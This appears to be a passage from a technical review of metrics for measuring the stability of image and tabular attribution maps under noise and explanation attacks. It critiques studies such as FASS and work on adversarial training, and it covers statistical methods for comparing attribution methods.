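On the flowers, diverse precision is 0.96 under attack and 0.98 under noise, although the ordinary intersections are 0.18 and 0.82. On Fashion MNIST, diverse precision is slightly higher under attack than under noise. A measure that gives nearly the same score to a strong attack and to random noise is of little use for testing stability. A much smaller k would leave more of the image uncovered and might make the measure workable.

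### The survey

To test whether LENS agrees with human judgement, Kamath and colleagues showed people a flower photograph and two Integrated Gradients maps in random order. One map came from the original image and the other from a version with random noise or an attack. The participants, who did not know which was which, chose one of five answers:

1. Both maps are similar and explain the image well.
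2. Both explain it well but are dissimilar.
3. Only map A explains it well, and B is different.
4. Only map B explains it well, and A is different.
5. Neither explains it well.

If A is the original map, the researchers count the third answer as agreement with the top-k intersection and the first, second and fourth as agreement with LENS. The main text reports 70.37 percent for LENS and 29.63 percent for the intersection. These figures belong to a single question, and the appendix lists two more:

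| Perturbation | Intersection | LENS-precision (w = 3) | Counted for LENS | Counted for intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.34 | 0.93 | 70.37% | 29.63% |
| Attack | 0.08 | 0.52 | 81.48% | 18.52% |
| Noise | 0.36 | 0.80 | 93.55% | 6.45% |

The paper doesn't state the number of participants. The percentages match 19 of 27, 22 of 27 and 29 of 31 answers, so the survey may have been very small. With 27 answers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the main figure would be about 52 to 84 percent.

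The way the answers were grouped is a bigger problem. Three of the four counted answers favour LENS, so people who picked among them at random would agree with LENS 75 percent of the time, more than the 70.37 percent reported. People who chose the second or fourth answer said that the two maps differ, which is also what a low intersection means. Only the first answer supports the claim that the maps are alike. For one attacked image, with an intersection of 0.36 and a LENS-precision of 0.88, more than half of the people counted for LENS had preferred the perturbed map, so they evidently saw a difference between the two.

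The result for noise is the most favourable, because 93.55 percent is well above 75. It suggests that noise rarely made the map look worse to people, but without the breakdown by answer we can't tell whether they thought the maps were similar. The survey therefore doesn't establish that LENS matches human perception better than the intersection does. A more direct test would be to ask people to rate the similarity of each pair, then correlate their ratings with both scores over many images.

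### How far the centre moves

LENS tells the evaluator whether a pixel has a match nearby, but not how far the unmatched pixels went. Centre-of-mass displacement, the quantity that the centre-of-mass attack maximises, gives a distance. If $I(x)_{ij}$ is the score at row i and column j of a map that sums to 1, the centre and its displacement are

$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I(x)_{ij}\,(i, j), \qquad \text{displacement} = \|C(x+\delta) - C(x)\|_2.$$

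In the first example, the line and the block get the same displacement for the same shift, regardless of their thickness. Displacement is measured in pixels, so it should be divided by the image's width or diagonal before comparing images of different sizes.

Ghorbani and colleagues compared this displacement with the rank correlation and the top-1,000 intersection, and found that it best matched how much the maps appeared to change. They also saw that random noise disturbed local pockets of the maps without changing their overall shape much. Like LENS, the displacement separates noise from an attack better than the intersection does. The measure is plausible, but the evidence that it matches perception is thin, because they relied on their own impression of example maps and reported neither a user study nor a correlation coefficient.

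A centre can also stay still while the map changes completely. If one hot patch in the middle of the image splits into two equal patches at the left and right edges, the displacement and the IoU are both 0. Faint background scores also dilute the displacement. If the top-k set holds 10 percent of the total importance and moves by 100 pixels while the rest stays put, the centre moves by only 10 pixels. Computing the centre from the top-k set alone avoids this dilution, but the displacement in the two-patch example would still be 0.

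### Changes in order

For tabular data or text, where there is no distance between features, evaluators often compare whole rankings. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) ranks features by absolute score before and after a perturbation and uses two correlations. If $R_i$ and $R'_i$ are the ranks of feature i in the two maps and d is the number of features, Spearman's correlation without ties is

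$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (R_i - R'_i)^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

Kendall's correlation looks at every pair of features and counts the C pairs that keep their order and the D pairs that reverse it:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{d(d-1)/2}.$$

Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. Spearman squares the differences in rank, so a few features that move a long way can dominate it. Kendall counts each reversed pair once, which makes it easier to interpret. At τ = 0.6, for example, 80 percent of the pairs have kept their order. The study uses Kendall for individual explanations and Spearman for broader trends.

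Neither gives extra weight to the top of the ranking. As *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) points out, swapping the first two features of a long list changes both correlations by the same amount as swapping the last two. Two other measures compare the top d features of each list, $A_d$ and $B_d$, at several depths. Average overlap takes the mean of $|A_d \cap B_d|/d$ for d from 1 to k. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), a study of how stable feature rankings are, uses it alongside the top-k IoU because it also detects changes of order inside the top k. Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, goes down the whole list with weights that shrink at each step:

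$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}, \qquad 0 < p < 1.$$

A small p puts most of the weight on the first few ranks. The table applies all of these measures to a list of six features. RBO is divided by its maximum for six features, so identical lists score 1.

| Change to the ranking | IoU (k = 2) | Average overlap (k = 2) | Spearman | Kendall | RBO, p = 0.5 | RBO, p = 0.9 |
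|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reverse ranks 3 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Swapping ranks 2 and 3 lowers the IoU to 0.33 but leaves Spearman at 0.94, because only two features moved, each by one place. Reversing ranks 3 to 6 leaves the top two intact, so the IoU is 1, but Spearman falls to 0.43. Only average overlap and RBO penalise the loss of first place more than a swap further down. But the choice of p in RBO can reverse a comparison, just as the choice of k can. Reversing ranks 3 to 6 lowers RBO less than swapping ranks 2 and 3 does at p = 0.5, but more at p = 0.9.

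The disagreement is far more extreme for images. If the top 1,000 pixels in a 224 by 224 map swap ranks with the next 1,000, so that each moves by 1,000 ranks, the IoU at k = 1,000 is 0 but Spearman is 0.9999. If the top 1,000 keep their ranks and the ranks of all the other pixels are shuffled at random, the IoU is 1 and Spearman is about 0.06. A high rank correlation on a pixel map is therefore almost no evidence that the pixels a user looks at have stayed the same.

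Measured results can conflict in the same way. In the random-noise results of Kamath and colleagues, MNIST has a higher mean intersection than Fashion MNIST (0.75 versus 0.54) but a lower Spearman correlation (0.53 versus 0.68). The black background of the digits probably explains part of this. Its pixels are all tied at zero in the clean map, and the noise puts them in an arbitrary order. Because most of an MNIST image is background, this lowers a correlation over all pixels but hardly affects the top 100. With so many ties, the short formula for Spearman is not exact, and the software should give tied pixels their average rank.

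Kamath and colleagues also compute Spearman and Kendall correlations after replacing each score with the average over its 3 by 3 neighbourhood. This raised both correlations on all four datasets they tested, since averaging removes some of the pixel-to-pixel jitter. Averaging doesn't focus either correlation on the top pixels.

### Using RBO on image regions

RBO works better on image regions than on individual pixels. With p = 0.9, the first 44 depths carry 99 percent of the weight, so the score for a map of 50,176 pixels would depend almost entirely on a few dozen of them. In *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025) divide the original image into segments and rank them by average heatmap value. They use the same segments for the perturbed image, so a small shift within a segment has little effect on the ranking.

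Two photographs, each perturbed in two ways, show that RBO and a pixel-by-pixel comparison respond to different changes. For one photograph, RBO is 0.78 after the first perturbation and 0.50 after the second, while the normalised L1 distance, based on the sum of the absolute differences in score, is 0.29 and 0.24. The second perturbation changes the order of the segments more, yet the distance is slightly smaller. For the other photograph, the heatmap's intensity hardly changes and the segments largely keep their order, so RBO stays at 0.86 and 0.83, yet the distance is twice as large in one case as in the other (0.44 and 0.22). Whether the change in order is what matters depends on what users do with the heatmap.

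RBO's formula sums over infinitely many depths, but real lists are finite. If the software stops at the last of N items, identical lists score $1 - p^N$ instead of 1. *GUDA* (2026), which ranks 16 artistic styles by their influence on an image generator, reports a maximum of about 0.815 at p = 0.9. At the same p, the maximum would be 0.65 for an image with ten segments and 0.99 for one with 50. Dividing the score by $1 - p^N$ makes scores comparable across images with different numbers of segments.

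### Changes in magnitude

Rankings and top-k sets both discard the size of the scores. Suppose six features have 60, 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6 percent of the importance, and an attack changes this to 20, 18, 17, 16, 15 and 14. The order is the same, so the IoU, Spearman, Kendall and RBO are all 1. But the explanation has changed from one dominant cause to six nearly equal ones, which could easily lead a user to a different decision.

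Cosine similarity detects this. It treats the two maps as vectors a and b and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

In the example, the cosine similarity is 0.72. Multiplying a whole map by a positive constant doesn't change the cosine, so it depends on how importance is distributed and not on the total. It can also be high when the ranking has changed completely. If the clean scores are 17.2, 17.0, 16.8, 16.6, 16.4 and 16.0 and the attack reverses them, the cosine is 0.999, Spearman is −1 and the top-2 IoU is 0. The cosine is the better guide here because the attack hasn't changed anything important.

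Wang and Kong's *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) proves that, under certain conditions, a higher cosine similarity goes with a higher expected Kendall correlation. This helps attacks and training because cosine similarity changes smoothly with the scores, so a search can follow its slope, whereas a count of reversed pairs changes in jumps. The result holds on average, so individual pairs such as the two above can be exceptions.

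If all scores are positive, even two unrelated maps have a cosine above 0. Their expected cosine is about 0.5 when the scores' standard deviation equals their mean. Subtracting each map's mean first lowers this to about 0 and turns the cosine into the Pearson correlation.

For images, *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses structural similarity (SSIM) instead of a rank correlation, on the grounds that images are spatial. SSIM compares the two maps in small windows at the same position and averages the results. For one window it is

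$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)},$$

where μ is the mean score in the window, σ² the variance, $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance between the maps, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The window makes the measure sensitive to local patterns, such as whether an edge or a patch is still there. But SSIM doesn't search for the pattern elsewhere, so a patch that moves further than the size of the window counts as lost.

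SSIM also gives a score of exactly 1 wherever both maps are zero. If the hot regions cover 5 percent of the image before the attack and a non-overlapping 5 percent after it, about 90 percent of the windows are blank in both maps, so the mean SSIM is around 0.9 even though the IoU is 0. Sparse maps therefore look stable under SSIM almost regardless of the attack. SSIM's constants are usually set for a fixed range of values, so rescaling a map can also change its score.

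### One pair of explanations, nine scores

The choice of measure can determine whether an explanation seems stable. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, used LIME to explain how a language model diagnosed a patient from a description of symptoms. They changed "vomit" to "puked" and "lot" to "lots". "Heartburn" stayed the most important word, "eat" and "choking" swapped second and fourth place, and "puked" replaced "vomit" in third place. Nine measures of similarity between the two explanations ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with the IoU at 0.72.

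The choice of measure also affected how often attacks seemed to succeed. Burger and colleagues counted an attack as successful once the similarity fell to a set threshold. On the symptom descriptions, with a threshold of 50 percent, the success rate was 98 percent by IoU and 8 percent by RBO with p = 0.9. They conclude that IoU is too sensitive for this purpose. But a 50 percent threshold doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. For lists of equal length, IoU falls to 0.50 when one third of the top words change, whereas a low RBO at p = 0.9 requires substantial changes near the top. A fairer comparison would set each measure's threshold relative to its scores for repeated LIME runs on the same text.

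Their most extreme measure, labelled Kendall's tau, gave the 0.10 and a success rate of 100 percent at the same threshold. But the formula in the paper counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, not the pairs that changed order. If the last of ten words moves to the front, every word changes position and the formula gives no agreement, while the true Kendall correlation is still 0.60. The result is therefore not evidence against Kendall's correlation.

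Burger and colleagues then propose giving partial credit for synonyms, so that replacing "vomit" with "puked" no longer counts as losing a feature. This accounts for similar meaning, as LENS accounts for distance. It needs the same kind of check, because a generous definition of synonyms would also make unrelated explanations score as more similar.

### Choosing a companion measure

Once the two maps exist, all of these measures take little computation, so there is no computational reason to report the IoU alone. But reporting all of them would make it easy for readers, or the evaluator, to pick the most flattering one. It's better to decide beforehand what kind of change would matter to a user and choose the measure that detects it.

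| Question | Measure | State with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the top pixels move away, or only shift slightly? | LENS in both directions | w and the score between unrelated images |
| How far did the importance move overall? | Centre-of-mass displacement | Image size, and whether it uses all pixels or the top k |
| Did the order within the top k change? | Average overlap | k |
| Did the ranking of a modest number of features change? | Kendall or Spearman | Treatment of ties |
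| Did the ranking change, with more weight on the top? | RBO | p and the correction for list length |
| Did the importance become more concentrated or more even? | Cosine similarity | The value between unrelated inputs |
| Did the local pattern of the map change? | SSIM | Window size, scaling and the share of blank area |

For photographs, LENS with a small w is probably the most useful addition, because it separates jitter caused by noise from a real change in location. For a table with 20 features, Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity are more useful.

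To report a worst case for a measure, the evaluator has to use an attack that targets that measure. An image that minimises the top-k overlap may barely move the centre of mass, but this doesn't show that the centre is hard to move. Unless the evaluator runs a separate search for the companion measure, its value only describes what this attack did to the map.

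## Comparing attribution methods and models

An evaluation produces one overlap score per image for each attribution method and network. Ranking the methods or networks by their mean scores can mislead if the scores come from different images, from attacks of unequal strength, or from too few images to tell a real difference from chance.

### Matching the conditions

A comparison of two attribution methods on one network should use the same images, perturbation budget, k and map grid for both. With random noise or a fixed alteration such as blurring, both methods can explain the same perturbed images. An explanation attack needs a separate search for each method, because a perturbation that rearranges a gradient map may hardly affect Grad-CAM.

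It's hard to define equal effort for attacks on different attribution methods. If both attacks get 300 steps, the one on Integrated Gradients, with 100 points along its path, takes about 100 times as much computation as the one on simple gradients. If both get the same computing time, the attack on Integrated Gradients can take only about three steps to the other's 300. A fairer rule is to add steps and restarts for each method until its overlap stops falling. This doesn't help with LIME, because a gradient search doesn't work on its maps, so a high score for LIME may only reflect a weak attack. Random noise is a better test for comparing LIME with gradient methods.

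### Paired differences

Some images are difficult for every method. Two methods may both get a high overlap on a photograph with one clear object and a low overlap on a cluttered one. This variation can hide a real difference between the methods, so the evaluator should subtract one method's score from the other's on each image and average the differences.

Suppose 200 images give method A a mean IoU of 0.53 and method B 0.50. The scores of each method have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the correlation between the two methods' scores is 0.8. The standard deviation of the differences is then

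$$\sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.20^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.20 \times 0.20} \approx 0.126.$$

The 95 percent confidence interval for the mean difference runs from about 0.01 to 0.05, so A is probably more stable. Treating the two lists of scores as unrelated gives an interval from about −0.01 to 0.07, which includes zero and so doesn't show which method is more stable.

These intervals assume that the mean difference roughly follows a bell curve, which the bootstrap doesn't require. It draws 200 images at random from the 200, with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then averages their differences, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the averages as the interval. If several images come from the same patient, the bootstrap should draw patients instead, because images of one patient tend to have similar scores.

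The interval accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. Retraining a network from a different random initialization can also change its heatmaps, so showing that one architecture is more stable than another requires several trained networks of each.

### The worst images

Two methods can have the same mean score even if one does much worse on some images. If method A scores 0.50 on every image, and method B scores 0.55 on 90 percent of them and 0.05 on the rest, both have a mean of 0.50. But one in ten of B's maps changes almost completely. The 5th percentile, the score that 5 percent of the images fall below, is 0.50 for A and 0.05 for B.

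Estimating a low percentile takes more images than estimating a mean. With 200 images, only ten lie below the 5th percentile, so its bootstrap interval will usually be wide. The share of images below a fixed score, such as 0.2, is easier to explain to a user and works just as well.

### How unequal retention biases a comparison

When the evaluator scores only pairs with an unchanged predicted class, two networks may be scored on different images. For example, if a test has 60 easy and 40 hard images, and network A keeps its predicted class on all of them while network B does so only on the easy ones, A is scored on all 100 images and B on only the 60 easy ones.

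| | Pairs retained | Mean IoU, easy images | Mean IoU, hard images | Mean IoU, retained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Network B | 60 | 0.55 | excluded | **0.55** |

B has the higher mean, but A is more stable on the 60 images that both retain, scoring 0.60 to B's 0.55. B's mean is higher because B fails on the hard images and the filter excludes them from its average. Comparing only the shared images doesn't measure stability on the hard ones, so the retention rates should appear next to the scores.

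Comparing attribution methods on a single network avoids this problem if all the methods explain the same perturbed images, because the predicted class depends on the network and not on the method. The problem can return if each method is attacked separately, because the attack may preserve the predicted class for one method but not for another.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

In April 2026, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar released the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), which by their count covers about 70,000 images and 6.4 million explanations. They compared Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a reference input and the image. They tested these methods on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-B/16, using images from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, whose scenes often contain several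 objects.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar perturbed each image in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50 percent increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. These are everyday disturbances that aren't optimized to damage the map. They acknowledge that the results therefore don't show which method would best resist an attack. Zhang and colleagues successfully attacked methods including Grad-CAM.

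The main score is the average of SSIM, a rescaled Spearman correlation, and the top-k IoU with k = 100 out of 150,528 colour values.

| Method | IoU, ImageNet | IoU, CIFAR-10 | IoU, COCO | Main score, ImageNet | Main score, CIFAR-10 | Main score, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.314 | 0.423 | 0.321 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.121 | 0.051 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
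| GradientSHAP | 0.037 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.072 | 0.131 | 0.065 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM has the highest main score for every combination of dataset and network. LIME ranks last by the main score but second by top-k IoU on all three datasets. The second-place ranking means little because LIME's top 100 values usually fit inside one segment and are therefore tied.

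The rescaled correlation is $(\rho + 1)/2$, so two unrelated rankings score 0.5 instead of 0. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scores 0.603, which Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar call moderate, but this corresponds to a weak correlation of $\rho = 0.21$. Grad-CAM's score of 0.966 corresponds to $\rho = 0.93$.

"Measuring Explanation Stability Under Adversarial Attack with Top-k IoU" suggests that Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid keeps small disturbances from affecting the ranking. This is plausible, and averaging the other methods' maps over blocks of the same size would show how much of Grad-CAM's lead the grid explains.

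They also conclude that the choice of attribution method matters more than the choice of network. Averaged over all results, Grad-CAM's main score is 0.21 higher than Integrated Gradients', while the largest difference between two networks for the same method is 0.09. The 0.09 figure is less reliable because each network has its own set of retained pairs.

### Retention figures that contradict each other

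The published retention rates for the five perturbations are:

| Perturbation | Mean retention | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 30.9% | 0.0–88.1% |
| Shift | 0.1% | 0.0–0.6% |
| Brightness | 0.8% | 0.0–9.0% |
| Noise | 34.5% | 0.0–94.4% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% | 0.0–11.7% |

A second table gives the means by dataset: 63.3 percent for ImageNet, 11.5 for CIFAR-10 and 28.9 for COCO. Both tables describe the same 60 combinations of dataset, network and perturbation, so their overall averages should agree, but the first averages 13.5 percent and the second 34.6.

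The figure for ImageNet is impossible if the first table is right, because the mean would be only 40.8 percent even if every network reached the highest listed retention for every perturbation. Leaving ImageNet out of the first table wouldn't explain the gap either, because CIFAR-10 and COCO alone average 20.2 percent. No shift condition could have retained the minimum of 553 pairs that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report for every condition, because 0.6 percent of the largest dataset's 40,000 images is only 240.

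A retention rate below 1 percent for a shift of 20 pixels would be surprising for ImageNet photographs, since a trained network usually still recognises an object after so small a shift. There may be an error in the filter, the tables or both. The scores are also inconsistent. According to the text, Grad-CAM's main score on ImageNet ranges from 0.790 to 0.829 across the four networks, but the results table gives a mean of 0.722, below all four. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that they have published their code and the scores for each image, so readers should be able to check which figures are correct.

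### Classification heads and rotated maps

A classifier's head is its last layer, which turns internal features into class scores. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar kept the heads trained for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They argue that this doesn't matter because the same head handles both the original and the perturbed image. The comparison is valid, but the prediction for a blurry, enlarged picture of a dog can easily flip between two of ImageNet's many dog breeds, and the filter then discards the picture.

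The COCO results have a more serious problem. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's head with a new 80-output layer and say they did no training on COCO. The new layers therefore probably had random weights, which would make the predicted class unrelated to the objects in the image. Yet Grad-CAM's top-k IoU is about the same on COCO (0.321) as on ImageNet (0.314). If the heads were random, this suggests that Grad-CAM's score depends little on whether the network can recognise anything.

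Rotation also creates an alignment problem. Rotating an image by 15 degrees shifts a point that is 60 pixels from the centre by about 16 pixels. Grad-CAM's top 100 values can cover a patch only about six pixels wide, so a heatmap that rotates perfectly with the object can have an overlap of 0 with the original heatmap. The paper doesn't mention rotating the maps back before comparing them.

This affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that tests with noise alone overestimate stability. Averaged over all methods except LIME, the top-k IoU was 0.099 for rotation and shift, 0.178 for brightness and noise, and 0.196 for JPEG compression. Some of this difference must come from comparing different parts of the scene. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar caution that the result is mainly a comparison of rotation with noise, because so few pairs were left for the other perturbations.

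### Two attribution methods and three chest X-ray networks

How networks rank can also depend on the attribution method. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, an ICML position paper, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's heatmaps after training only the new head with its heatmaps after fine-tuning all the layers. The X-rays stayed the same, so the scores measure drift during fine-tuning, not stability under attack.

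Elangovan and Ting used two variants of Grad-CAM: LayerCAM, which weights every cell of a feature grid separately, and Grad-CAM++, which keeps Grad-CAM's single weight per grid but calculates it from higher-order derivatives. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1, computed the threshold IoU of the regions above 0.2, and also reported the correlation between the two maps.

| Network | IoU, LayerCAM | IoU, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
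|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | **0.777** | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | **0.690** | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | **0.403** | **0.506** |

InceptionV3 has the highest IoU under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the highest under Grad-CAM++. All three networks had an area under the ROC curve above 0.99 after fine-tuning, so these rankings could not have been predicted from their accuracy. Elangovan and Ting avoided the retention problem by using only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

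The size of the differences depends on how the scores are averaged. The mean weights each class by the inverse of its frequency, so tuberculosis, with 4.2 percent of the test images, makes up 53 percent of it. InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM is 0.078 with these weights but only 0.019 in a paired test in the appendix, which the results for the separate classes indicate counts every image equally. The reported effect size implies a 95 percent interval of about 0.01 to 0.03, so the lead is real for these images but small. DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is 0.127 in the same kind of test.

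Pneumonia is the only class in which the network with the higher mean IoU depends on the attribution method. DenseNet201 leads under both methods for normal lungs and COVID-19, and InceptionV3 leads under both for tuberculosis and lung opacity. The overall ranking reverses mostly because the size of these leads changes. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's mean IoU falls from 0.720 under LayerCAM to 0.404 under Grad-CAM++, while DenseNet201's barely changes. The difference can be much larger for a single image. For one COVID-19 image, InceptionV3's IoU was 0.949 under LayerCAM and 0.071 under Grad-CAM++.

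Under both methods, ranking the networks by correlation reverses their ranking by IoU. This may be because the regions above 0.2 cover much of the image. Two large regions overlap heavily even if the scores inside them have little in common, which could explain why InceptionV3 has an IoU of 0.777 but a correlation of only 0.220. Elangovan and Ting don't report the size of the regions. A top-k IoU at a fixed percentage would make the regions the same size.

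"Measuring Explanation Stability Under Adversarial Attack with Top-k IoU" concludes that a claim about stability should name the attribution method, or hold up under at least two methods with different mathematical foundations. One objection is that the methods measure different things, so disagreement is to be expected. The paper replies that this is why one method can't support a general claim, which seems right. Its advice to prefer DenseNet201 where explanations are critical has less support, because it relies on two closely related methods and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

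### A comparison without images

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (August 2026), the intrusion-detection study, also compares the explanations of several models, which classify network traffic by 39 features. With so few features, two unrelated explanations would have an expected top-5 IoU of about 0.07. The study accepts a perturbation only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's attack confidence score changes by no more than 0.05. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar left this kind of stricter filter for later work.

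A random forest, which averages many decision trees, had the most stable explanations overall. XGBoost, which builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, detected attacks slightly better, but its top features changed more. However, explaining 5,000 decisions took 701 seconds for the random forest and 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, so a security team might reasonably accept XGBoost's less stable explanations.

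The top five features can also change because several features carry the same information. XGBoost's own importance measure gave by far the most weight to one feature, Number, but retraining without it changed the detection score by less than 0.0001. If other features can replace the most important one, a small perturbation may well change which of them reach the top five.

### Training networks for stable explanations

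Changing the network's training may make its maps more stable without changing the attribution method. The oldest approach is adversarial training, which was designed to protect predictions. At each step it finds a perturbation that raises the classification error and trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. With L as the classification error and θ as the network's weights, it solves

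$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x + \delta, y; \theta)\right].$$

According to Kamath and colleagues, Chen and colleagues proposed the first defence against Ghorbani and colleagues' explanation attack in 2019, in *Robust Attribution Regularization*. Their method adds a penalty to the training objective that keeps Integrated Gradients from changing between nearby inputs. In outline, defences of this type solve

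$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(x, y; \theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(I(x), I(x+\delta)\big)\right],$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The inner maximisation is essentially the attacker's own problem. Singh and colleagues, in a preprint from the same year, instead trained the network so that its gradient map lines up with the image. R2ET, a later method, aims to protect the ranking of the top features.

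Kamath and colleagues tested adversarial training and a version of Chen and colleagues' method on flower photographs. Under the top-k attack, both gave Integrated Gradients a higher mean intersection than normal training did. The same held for the handwritten digits, clothing and traffic signs that Chen and colleagues had used.

### Adversarial training under random noise

The result was different on ImageNet, where Kamath and colleagues compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one under random sign noise. The table gives the top-k intersection and the LENS-recall with a tolerance of three pixels. Image × gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its slope, and LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer.

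| Attribution method | Intersection, normal | Intersection, adversarial | LENS, normal | LENS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Image × gradient | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

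Adversarial training lowered the intersection for four methods, including simple gradients, and raised it for DeepLIFT and LRP, so whether it appears to help or harm stability depends on which method is tested. It also changed the ranking of the methods. Simple gradients were the most stable on the normal network, while DeepLIFT was clearly the most stable on the adversarially trained one.

Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP improve slightly on LENS-recall instead of getting worse. But the small differences are weak evidence, because most of these LENS scores are between 0.65 and 0.79, and scattered top pixels could reach about 0.62 by chance if k was 1,000. On the adversarially trained network, image × gradient and GradientSHAP have almost identical scores on every measure, which is odd for two different methods and worth checking.

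Adversarial training can make the scores in an attribution map more stable but their ranking less stable. Suppose the scores of two pixels differ by 1.0 and noise shifts each by up to 0.4. They can't swap places, because the gap can shrink by at most 0.8. If training reduces the gap to 0.1 and the maximum shift to 0.08, each score changes less, but the pixels can now swap places. Kamath and colleagues cite a theoretical result that adversarial training stabilises Integrated Gradients as measured by the sum of absolute changes, but this doesn't guarantee a stable top-k set.

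Kamath and colleagues conclude that the benefit of adversarial training disappears on larger datasets, but their ImageNet table supports this only for random noise. It doesn't show whether the benefit also disappears under explanation attacks, where the training helped on the smaller datasets.

### Adding a smoothing layer

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, March 2026) combines adversarial training with a filter inside the network. After the first block of layers, the filter slightly blurs each feature grid, mixes the blurred grids and adds the result to the originals. The blur is meant to dampen abrupt changes in the features, which would otherwise reach the gradient map.

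The comparison uses networks trained on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It covers attribution maps for 1,000 test images per dataset that the normal, adversarial and smoothed networks all classified correctly. A lower relative output stability means a more stable map.

| | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
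| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Output stability, simple gradients, Fashion MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Output stability, simple gradients, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Output stability, simple gradients, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Output stability, Integrated Gradients, Fashion MNIST | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| Output stability, Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
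| Output stability, Integrated Gradients, ImageNette | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made relative output stability worse in all six comparisons. Smoothing recovered some of the loss each time, though very little for simple gradients on CIFAR-10, and never restored it to the normal network's level. A second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, which would be better than normal training, so at least that result is uncertain.

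Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the first two datasets and by 25 on ImageNette, where smoothing lowered it by another 4. Accuracy under a prediction attack, however, rose from 4.8 to 54.3 percent on CIFAR-10, but only from 1.6 to 12.2 percent on ImageNette. Guessing among ImageNette's ten classes would give 10 percent, so the ImageNette networks are poor examples of robust training.

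The order was reversed when similarity was measured by SSIM. Under random noise, the adversarially trained networks' maps were more similar to the originals than the normal networks' maps were, and smoothing increased the similarity further. Bhusal and colleagues interpret the two results as a trade-off in which adversarial training makes maps more stable against changes in the input but less stable relative to changes in the output.

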